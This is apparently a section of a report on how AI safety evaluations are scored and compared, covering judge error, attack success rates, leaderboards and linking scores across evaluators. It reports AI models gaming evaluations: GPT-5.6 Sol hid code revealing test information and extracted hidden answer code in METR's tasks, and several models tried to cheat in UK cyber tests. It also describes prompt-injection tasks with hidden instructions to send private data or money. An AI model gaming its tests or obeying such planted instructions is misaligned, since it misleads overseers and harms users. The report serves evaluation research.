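Most tests produce more responses than people can read, so a program or another AI model usually scores them. The simplest scoring programs search for common refusal phrases and count every response without one as a successful attack.

Nguyen and colleagues compared such a keyword check with two AI judges, using eight attack methods on three open models. For one method, the success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword check, 62.7% according to the first AI judge and 2.7% according to the second. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request in other words, without refusing it or giving any help.

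No single adjustment would make the two AI judges' scores agree. The second judge was much stricter than the first on that method, but on another it reported a success rate of 37.3% where the first reported zero. Nguyen and colleagues didn't have reliable human labels for the responses, so they can't say which judge made more mistakes.

With such labels, an evaluator can work out how a judge's errors affect the score. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of safe responses that it correctly passes. If u is the true share of unsafe responses, then on average:

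reported rate = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

Judges with different error rates can report different scores for the same responses. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are unsafe. A judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag 0.70 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 4.45% of the responses as unsafe. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%, more than twice as many.

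The first judge catches more of the unsafe responses, but just over half of the responses it flags are safe. False alarms have a large effect because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 19 to 1. The second judge's estimate is closer to the true rate of 5% partly by luck, because its false alarms offset some of the unsafe responses it misses.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

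u = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first judge, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5%, and for the second, (0.0445 − 0.01) / 0.69, also 5%. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the model under test, and they may not. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true failure rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if most of its errors are missed unsafe responses for the first model and false alarms for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study that found such a difference, in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

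Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and its errors are independent. If a model gives 100 safe responses to a request, the judge has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one. An evaluator who counts a request as failed if any response is flagged would then report that a safe model fails on almost every request.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 undisguised requests 100 times each. The keyword check counted all 50 as succeeding at least once, while the stricter AI judge counted half. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject. Even the lower figure is worrying, because the same judge had found no successes when the model answered each request only once.

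Judges built for safety work also disagree with each other. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their models' responses through LlamaGuard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.48 and 0.47, about the same as Wang and colleagues' human scorers on the White House commitments. The table shows the share of responses that each judge flagged as unsafe.

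| Subject of the request | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but the rates for individual topics differ widely. ShieldGemma flagged almost no responses about fraud, but it flagged more responses about chemical weapons than either of the others did. It checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and financial wrongdoing doesn't fit neatly under any of these. A model would probably look very safe in a test that included many questions about fraud and used ShieldGemma to check the responses.

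The choice of judge may matter less for comparing models than for measuring how often each one fails. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found generally consistent trends across models and conditions, whichever judge they used. They counted a response as unsafe only if at least two of the three judges flagged it, which limits the effect of one judge's blind spots.

### How does the evaluator add up the results?

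Zhang and colleagues scored each model on nine severe risks and took a simple average. Higher scores indicate greater safety. The last column below shows how leaving out one of the nine tests, WMDP, affects the average. WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

| Model | Average of nine tests | Manipulation | WMDP | Average without WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
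| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.9 (1st) | 1.1 | 93.2 | 72.6 (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 (2nd) | 33.3 | 66.9 | 74.5 (1st) |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.1 (3rd) | 23.3 | 74.4 | 73.0 (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9 (5th) | 4.4 | 55.8 | 72.7 (3rd) |

Kimi K2 Thinking has the best average score but ties for the worst score on manipulation. Without WMDP, it drops from first to fourth. All nine tests have the same weight, but tests on which the models' scores differ more have more influence on the ranking. WMDP scores range from 54 to 93, whereas on two other tests the models average about 95% and most score almost the same.

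Zhang and colleagues report that no model leads on more than two of the nine risks. This is true only if ties are excluded, because GPT-4o leads alone on two risks and ties for first on two more. GPT-4o would also come first if the evaluator ranked the models by their worst result, since every model did worst on manipulation and GPT-4o had the highest score there. A developer that needs a model to be acceptable on every risk should look at the worst result, because a good average can hide a serious weakness.

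Small samples also add uncertainty. If 15 of 50 requests succeed, the rate is 30%, but the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

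Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must be a good estimate of its quantity.

They explain the first condition with a medical example. A researcher who compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one would learn little about which treatment is better, however many patients took part. Comparisons of attack methods sometimes have the same flaw. One study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. It had drawn 392 responses per request for its own method and picked the most promising, but had drawn only one for the rival. A method with a 1% chance of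 success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but these figures don't show that it is.

To check whether a comparison is coherent, a reader needs to know what Chouldechova and colleagues call each test's threat model: what counts as a success, which kinds of harmful request the test is meant to represent, and what resources and information the attacker has. The reader also needs to know how the evaluator turned individual responses into a rate. If two tests differ on any of these, their results may measure different things. Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn rates, for example, are both useful, but comparing one company's single-turn rate with another's multi-turn rate makes no sense.

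Two tests can share a threat model and still fail the second condition. The requests may be a poor sample of the harms the evaluator cares about, as with the questions about dating apps. The judge may also make different errors on different models, so a comparison can be unfair even if the same judge scores every model with the same overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the judge's performance separately for each model and, where it matters, for each attack method.

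Readers can rarely correct a bad comparison because few studies publish enough detail. Recalculating a rate for a different number of attempts or another judge requires the record of every response. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't tell from a paper or its code how the researchers had calculated the rate. They also had to run new experiments for their own case study because existing records weren't detailed enough.

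### AILuminate grades models against other models

Comparing a model's failure rate with that of a familiar model makes it easier to interpret. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this in AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice. A set of specially trained AI models flags responses that break the test's rules.

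MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades depend on a reference, which combines the results of two open models. MLCommons picks the two that perform best on the test among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The last column shows what each grade would mean if the reference broke the rules in 2% of its responses.

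| Grade | Rule | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |

This scale is easy to understand, because a grade of Good means that a model is about as safe as the best small open models. But because grades are relative to a reference, a model's grade can change when the model doesn't. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference that broke the rules in 1% of its responses, a model that did so in 0.9% would fall from Very Good to Good. Only the top grade has a fixed standard, and no system had reached it when MLCommons published the first results of its later jailbreak test. The bands are also wide, so one model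 graded Good can break the rules almost three times as often as another.

The same model can also get different grades in different languages. MLCommons rates Google's Gemma 2 9B Very Good in English but only Good in French. The French results also list models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met the requirements but have no grade, because their developers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out.

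MLCommons says a good grade means only that its test found no critical weakness. The test uses artificial requests and doesn't cover long conversations. A company that quotes its grade must name the language, the version of the test and the system, and give the date it looked up the result. The date matters because the English results cover models from late 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and are of little help in choosing between current ones.

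The standard AILuminate test also leaves out jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons tested these separately and reported in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that 35 of 39 text models got a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. These results are good evidence that an ordinary safety grade overstates how safely a model will behave under attack, but buyers can't use them to choose a model because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* removed the models' names.

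### Two security vendors' leaderboards

Cisco and F5, which both sell security products, publish rankings that name models. These rankings focus on deliberate attacks, while AILuminate's standard test covers users who have harmful intentions but only modest knowledge.

Cisco's leaderboard gives single-turn and multi-turn results equal weight, according to the technology blog pinishv. It tests models without additional guardrails, such as filters that block harmful responses. AILuminate grades some models, including Mistral Large, together with such filters. A model that relies on an outside filter could therefore do well on AILuminate and badly on Cisco's leaderboard, and each result would be accurate for the system tested.

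F5 publishes two scores, CASI and ARS. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) describes CASI as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to common attacks. ARS covers attacks on AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a CASI score of 98.01. F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* criticises plain attack success rates for treating all attacks as equal. CASI is a composite that also takes into account differences in the attacks' impact, so the score doesn't mean that the model resisted 98.01% of attacks. Considering impact is sensible, since giving away a recipe for a weapon is a worse failure than swearing. But it adds another judgement about weights, so a reader can't convert a CASI score back into a success rate.

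The attacks change as well. CalypsoAI, which created CASI and now belongs to F5, adds over 10,000 new attack prompts to its library each month, according to F5 Labs. New attacks make it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test, but they also mean that a model's score could fall because the test got harder.

F5 and Cisco both profit when customers worry about attacks on AI models. F5 sells tools that control how AI systems are used and what data they can reach, as well as the attack-testing product that CalypsoAI says powers the leaderboards. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product for protecting AI systems, and SiliconANGLE reports that the test results are meant to inform it. Cisco's researchers conclude that companies need protection outside the model. The high multi-turn rates support this conclusion, but Cisco also sells that kind of protection. Neither vendor has an obvious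 reason to favour one AI developer over another, so their commercial interests are more reason to doubt how alarming the scores look than to doubt how the models rank.

### One evaluator, one model and three results

Even a single evaluator can get very different results for the same model by changing one scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This measures capability, but it matters for safety because a model that can do long research tasks alone might speed up AI development beyond human control.

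GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It had to decide how to score those attempts.

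| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

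Each treatment has some merit. Counting cheating as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest research, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, so 11.3 hours may be an underestimate. Counting cheating as a success rewards the model for a different skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in the software around it. That skill can also be dangerous, but a time horizon measures it poorly.

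METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions or tone.

Other evaluators will also have to decide how to score cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five models in its latest cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). METR suspects that the wording of a task and the instructions given to the model affect how often it cheats. Two evaluators could therefore use the same scoring rule and still get different results if one explained the task's rules more clearly to the model.

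## Can scores from different evaluators be put on one scale?

Exam boards have been converting scores between tests for about a century, a practice called linking. They do this because they write new versions of an exam to prevent cheating, and no two versions are equally hard. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the practice to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War.

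Linking scores can serve three goals, some more demanding than others. An exam board may only want to predict how a student who took one test would do on another. It may want a table showing which scores on two tests are equally good within some group of students, as exists for the ACT and the SAT, two American college admission tests. Or it may want interchangeable scores, so that nobody needs to know which version of a test a student took. Moses reserves the word "equating" for this last goal.

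### What interchangeable scores require

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) lists five requirements for equating test scores. Applying them to SaferAI's percentages and the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grades shows what each requirement would mean for AI ratings.

1. Both tests measure the same construct. SaferAI rates written frameworks, while FLI rates how responsibly a company behaves overall.
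2. Both tests are equally reliable. Neither evaluator publishes enough for outsiders to check this.
3. The conversion is symmetrical. If 30% converts to 2.3, then 2.3 must convert back to 30%.
4. Test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other. Google DeepMind has an obvious reason to prefer FLI's.
5. The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers it comes from. Dorans and Holland call this population invariance.

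Moses adds that both tests must be highly reliable as well as equally reliable, and that they need the same conditions, such as instructions, timing and scoring procedures. He treats the requirements as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly. Two versions of one exam can come close because the same organisation writes both to the same specification.

Tests from different organisations are much harder to link. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests for American schoolchildren. Opponents suggested that statisticians could link the existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether this would work. The council's committee, which included Holland, concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that putting the full range of state and commercial tests on a single scale was not feasible. It also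 rejected converting individual students' scores to the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of what students know.

In *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, Fisher (2001) argues that the committee got this result because it judged tests by their content, when it should have checked statistically whether their questions measured one underlying quantity. Test designers can find and remove questions that behave inconsistently across groups, and the rest might then support a common scale. This is a reason to build better tests, but it doesn't make the total scores of existing tests convertible. AI evaluators also have to choose between linking their existing scores and designing new evaluations.

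### Converting SaferAI's scores to FLI's scale

The simplest conversion gives two sets of scores the same average and the same standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are:

y = μ_F + (σ_F / σ_S) × (x − μ_S)

Here x is a company's SaferAI score and y is the equivalent on FLI's scale. μ_S and μ_F are the average scores from SaferAI and FLI, and σ_S and σ_F are the standard deviations.

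SaferAI, FLI, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index have five rated companies in common. For those five, SaferAI's scores average 24.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.30 points, and FLI's December 2025 scores average 1.866, with a standard deviation of 0.626. One SaferAI point therefore corresponds to 0.626 / 7.30, or about 0.0857, on FLI's scale. Google DeepMind's 20% is 4.8 points below SaferAI's average, so it converts to 1.866 − 0.0857 × 4.8, or about 1.45.

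| Company | SaferAI's score | Converted to FLI's scale | FLI's own score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.65 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | −0.02 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.57 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | +0.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.45 (D+) | 2.08 (C) | −0.63 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.54 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | +0.44 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.11 (D) | 1.17 (D) | −0.06 |

Three companies keep their letter grades, but Meta gains one step and Google DeepMind loses two. The average error is 0.28, about one grade step, which is too large for comparing companies in the middle of the table.

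These errors make the conversion look more accurate than it is, because Google DeepMind's own scores helped to set it. A conversion based on only the other four companies turns 20% into 1.28, a D. Leaving out Meta instead turns 20% into 1.65. The conversion depends on which companies are used to set it, so it fails the requirement of population invariance. This matters most when estimating an FLI grade for a company that FLI hasn't rated, such as G42.

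A formula designed for prediction does only slightly better. Because the two sets of scores don't match perfectly (their ordinary correlation is 0.83), it pulls each estimate towards the average. Google DeepMind's predicted score rises to 1.52, still well short of 2.08. The predictions also don't reverse exactly. Anthropic's 34% from SaferAI predicts an FLI score of 2.52, but an FLI score of 2.52 predicts a SaferAI score of only 31%.

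### Why better arithmetic would not help

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, so any formula that converts higher SaferAI scores into higher grades will keep Meta ahead. FLI ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. To match that order, a formula would have to convert 21% into a lower grade than 20%, and a company could then raise its converted grade by making its safety framework slightly worse.

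The formula's only input is a mark for written frameworks, so two companies with equally good frameworks will get the same converted score, even if FLI would give one a B and the other a D for everything else they do.

The ACT and the SAT have a milder version of this problem. Moses describes a case where researchers linked an ACT total that was 25% maths to an SAT total that was 50% maths. The conversion differed between men and women and between ethnic groups, largely because the two totals weighted maths differently. Safety frameworks make up all of SaferAI's rating and a sixth of FLI's, so a company that writes well about safety would need a different conversion from one that mostly does research.

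FLI grades safety frameworks as a separate domain, so the comparison can be limited to scores for frameworks. The same calculation with those domain scores converts Google DeepMind's 20% to 1.83, but FLI's reviewers gave it 2.45. The error of 0.62 is almost the same as before. Converting totals cannot show which evaluator's judgment of the framework was better, so measuring the same construct is necessary for linking scores but not enough.

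Fisher quotes Dorans and Holland's warning that linking methods produce an answer even when two tests are unsuitable for linking, and that the data rarely show that anything is wrong. For example, the formula above would also put SaferAI's scores and the companies' share prices on one scale, though the result would be meaningless.

### Joining tests through anchors

A common scale is a more promising idea for model tests than for company ratings, because different evaluators can test the same models. Suppose one evaluator's attacks succeed 10% of the time on the models it tests, and another's succeed 30% of the time on a different set of models. The second set may be less safe, or the second evaluator's attacks may be stronger. If both evaluators also test the same model, and the first's attacks succeed 10% of the time and the second's 30%, the gap is probably due to the attacks.

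The shared model serves as an anchor. Any one model could be unusually vulnerable to one evaluator's methods, so a reliable link between scales needs several shared models. Shared questions can also be anchors. The SAT used them as early as 1941 to compare groups of students who took different versions of the test.

Item response models use anchors to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In the simplest one, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

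P = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Someone who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than someone who correctly answers the same number of easy ones. Two people can therefore be compared even if they answered different questions, as long as enough other people answered both sets.

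Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to whole capability tests. The authors work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the project. They estimate a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model slightly above their level gets most of them right.

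Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. These values are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. The table applies their capability estimates to WinoGrande and to an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
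|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 1% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 10 points on one test and 62 on the other, although the capability gap is 1.05 units in both cases. Raw scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be averaged fairly, but the statistical model can account for both leads with that single gap.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the common scale depends on different benchmarks having tested some of the same models. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would do little to link the benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the method, with rescaled numbers, for its regularly updated Capabilities Index.

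There is fairly good evidence that the scale measures something real. The capability estimates account for about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a log scale. *Messier* (2026), a collection of AI agent test results, fits a Rasch model to individual tasks and ranks 74 models in much the same order as Epoch's index, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Some of this agreement may come from overlapping test results, but the order doesn't seem to depend on one team's formula.

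A single number still hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability, and the other, called "Claudiness", is strong coding with weaker vision and maths.

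The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the evidence. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make the method count its evidence about twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they use average scores because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

Chains of overlapping tests can distort a scale too. Schools use such chains to follow pupils from one grade to the next, and Moses reports that critics have compared the resulting scale to a ruler that bends. A one-unit gap between two old AI models may not mean quite the same as a one-unit gap between two new ones.

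### What safety tests would need

A safety version of the index would need much more overlap than evaluators now provide. Several evaluators would have to test the same dozen or more models, using the same versions and settings, and publish the results under the models' names. They would also have to agree on judges and the number of attempts, or publish every response so that others could recalculate the rates.

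Evaluators could also use shared attacks as anchors, but an anchor has to stay the same, and developers can train their models to resist any attack they have seen. A model's score on the anchor would then improve more than its resistance to new attacks, and linking scores through the anchor would make the evaluator's other attacks look harder than they are. School exam boards handle similar risks by keeping shared questions secret. AI evaluators could do the same with shared attacks, though a developer that hosts its own model can see the attacks evaluators send to it.

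The more serious difficulty is that safety may not be a single trait. The capability index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but a model's results vary much more across safety tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, Kimi K2 Thinking came first on severe risks but in the lowest tier on everyday ones.

Some safety tests reward opposite behavior, such as those for harmful answers and those for needless refusals. An item response model with one safety number and positive slopes implies that a safer AI model should do better on both. If an AI model refused everything, the formula would have to treat its results as noise or give it a middling safety number, similar to that of an AI model with average performance on each test.

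A more capable model may recognise a disguised attack that fools a weaker one, but it may also know more about making weapons, which counts against it on a test of dangerous knowledge. An index that combined the two tests might measure capability, with greater capability raising the score on some questions and lowering it on the rest.

A general safety factor may still exist. A researcher could check by running twenty varied safety tests on fifty models and measuring how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. If it explained most of the variation, a single scale would be reasonable, provided the tests covered deception, misuse and needless refusals in sensible proportions. With fifteen jailbreak tests and one deception test, the factor would mostly measure resistance to jailbreaks.

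It is safer to start with a separate scale for each risk. Ulurmak and Kurban do something similar in an exploratory audit of ten models, which combines company documents, public safety reports and independent evaluations. They report capability, behaviour in tests and governance disclosures separately, and advise against merging them into one safety score. Presenting every model in the same layout lets readers see which kinds of evidence exist for each, but it doesn't make a 20% attack success rate from one evaluator equivalent to 20% from another. Ulurmak and Kurban describe their results as a source of hypotheses and leave ranking and certification to standardised independent tests.

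### Does the same test give the same result everywhere?

Linking also assumes that a test gives about the same result whoever runs it. Government institutes have begun to work on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have held three joint exercises. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025 (UK AI Security Institute, *International joint testing exercise*). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

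*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint testing exercise, which tested AI agents. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cyberattacks.

In the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Korean and Kiswahili. Some tasks were requests for the agent to commit fraud. Others were innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could do no real harm. Singapore ran the main tests on two unnamed models, and people from the participating institutes then judged the results in their own languages.

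The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. Two AI judges also scored the results. One disagreed with the human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

Pass rates in different languages are hard to compare because each institute judged between one and three languages, so a low rate might reflect a less safe agent or a stricter institute. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same behaviour, and that some more readily marked tasks as impossible to assess. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, chance also adds a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

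Translation could also change what the test measured. The smaller model's pass rate on the sensitive-information tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that the model often passed because it was worse at carrying out hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. On other tasks, an agent that couldn't use its tools counted as a failure, so the same lack of skill could raise or lower a model's safety score.

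For the cyber strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They first used common settings, including ten attempts per task, to make sure their systems were consistent. Each institute then changed different settings.

The choice of benchmark affected success the most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions to the agent made no significant difference, and doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process added almost no successes. One model did worse at higher temperatures, while the other hardly changed. These results suggest which settings need the most care in a common protocol, at least for these two models.

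Small faults in the test environment also affected scores. One task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the Intercode records found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but two institutes with slightly different computers could easily have got different scores.

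The exercise provides little evidence of how large such differences between institutes usually are. It was meant to improve methods, and the participants divided the work to save time. To measure the differences, every institute would have had to run the complete test on the same models and score the results without consulting the others.

### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

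*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic's researchers used simulated situations to look for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing and help with misuse. They also tested whether models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. Some safeguards outside the models were switched off, so the results apply to the models, not the products customers use. The researchers judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models.

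A favourable assessment from a competitor is more persuasive than one from the developer itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether they would get the same result from the same test. If Claude had looked worse on OpenAI's tests than on Anthropic's, the reason could have been the tests, the people running them or both.

The design could be extended so that each company runs both sets of tests on both companies' models. Readers could then separate the effect of the test from the effect of the company running it. The models would also act as anchors for linking the two sets of scores, though a handful of models would be too few for a precise link. The companies would have to repeat the work often as new models came out. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time they published.

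### Proficiency testing

Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water have a routine way to check whether they get the same results. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which measure them without knowing the expected answer. ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard, sets requirements for the organisations that run these schemes. A common way to score each laboratory is the z-score:

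z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser assigned to the sample, and σ is the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

Suppose four AI evaluators test the same model with the same attacks. The organiser has assigned the model an attack success rate of 20% and accepts a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

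| Evaluator | Reported attack success rate | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 0.3 | Satisfactory |
| B | 16% | −1.3 | Satisfactory |
| C | 27% | 2.3 | Warning |
| D | 8% | −4.0 | Unsatisfactory |

Evaluator D makes the model look safest and has the worst result. Its judge may be missing unsafe responses, or its software may be cutting them short.

An organiser could find out which by running the scheme in two stages. It would first send every evaluator the same saved responses, to test only their judging. Then it would ask them to run the attacks themselves on the same model. If Evaluator D did well in the first stage and badly in the second, the fault would probably be in how it ran the model.

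The samples would have to be large. With 100 attacks and a true success rate of 20%, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 4 points, more than the organiser allows for all sources of variation combined. With 1,000 attacks, it would be at most 1.3 points. The model would also have to stay the same throughout, which is easy to ensure with downloaded weights but requires the developer's cooperation if the developer hosts the model.

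Choosing the assigned value is harder for AI than for drinking water. A chemist can add a known amount of lead to a sample, but nobody can build a model with a known rate of unsafe behaviour. A panel of people could label the saved responses, although the joint exercise shows that people disagree too. For the second stage, the organiser might have to use the evaluators' median result. This would be a mistake if the evaluators chose their own attacks, because the most skilled attacker's result could be furthest from the median and therefore be judged the least accurate.

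Company ratings could have proficiency tests too. SaferAI publishes its criteria and the reasons for its marks, so an organiser could ask several teams to score the same safety framework with SaferAI's checklists, without seeing SaferAI's own marks. If their totals differed by ten points, SaferAI's one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind would mean very little. Converting SaferAI's scores to FLI's scale would also carry an uncertainty of nearly three grade steps, and any difference in what the two ratings measure would add to it.

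## What do competing ratings do to developers and to a common standard?

When a company has several ratings that don't convert into one another, it can engage in rating shopping, which means choosing or publicising only the evaluator that gives the most favourable result. This is one of the main arguments for having fewer evaluators and a common standard. Developers can also focus on whatever raises their scores most easily, or refuse to take part. A buyer or official who sees three different results for one company may not know whether they reflect real differences or noise. Supporters of having several evaluators argue that evaluators catch one another's mistakes, and that errors in a single standard do more damage.

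### What could a developer gain by quoting its best rating?

When ratings differ, a developer can quote only the one that ranks it highest. FLI, SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index all rated the same five developers in 2025. If each developer quoted only its best rank from the four, Anthropic would be first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind second, Meta third and xAI fourth. Their average rank would be 2.4, compared with 3 in any single ranking of five companies. No company would be last, although xAI came last in three of the four ratings. OpenAI could also claim a first place by quoting Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. This example isn't evidence that any of the five has quoted ratings selectively.

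Developers can suppress the results of some model tests more easily than they can suppress company ratings. Some kept their models' grades out of AILuminate's French results, for example, so a buyer can't tell whether the missing grades were good or bad. But Stanford scored xAI without a report from the company, and FLI graded Mistral, which objects to FLI's method.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

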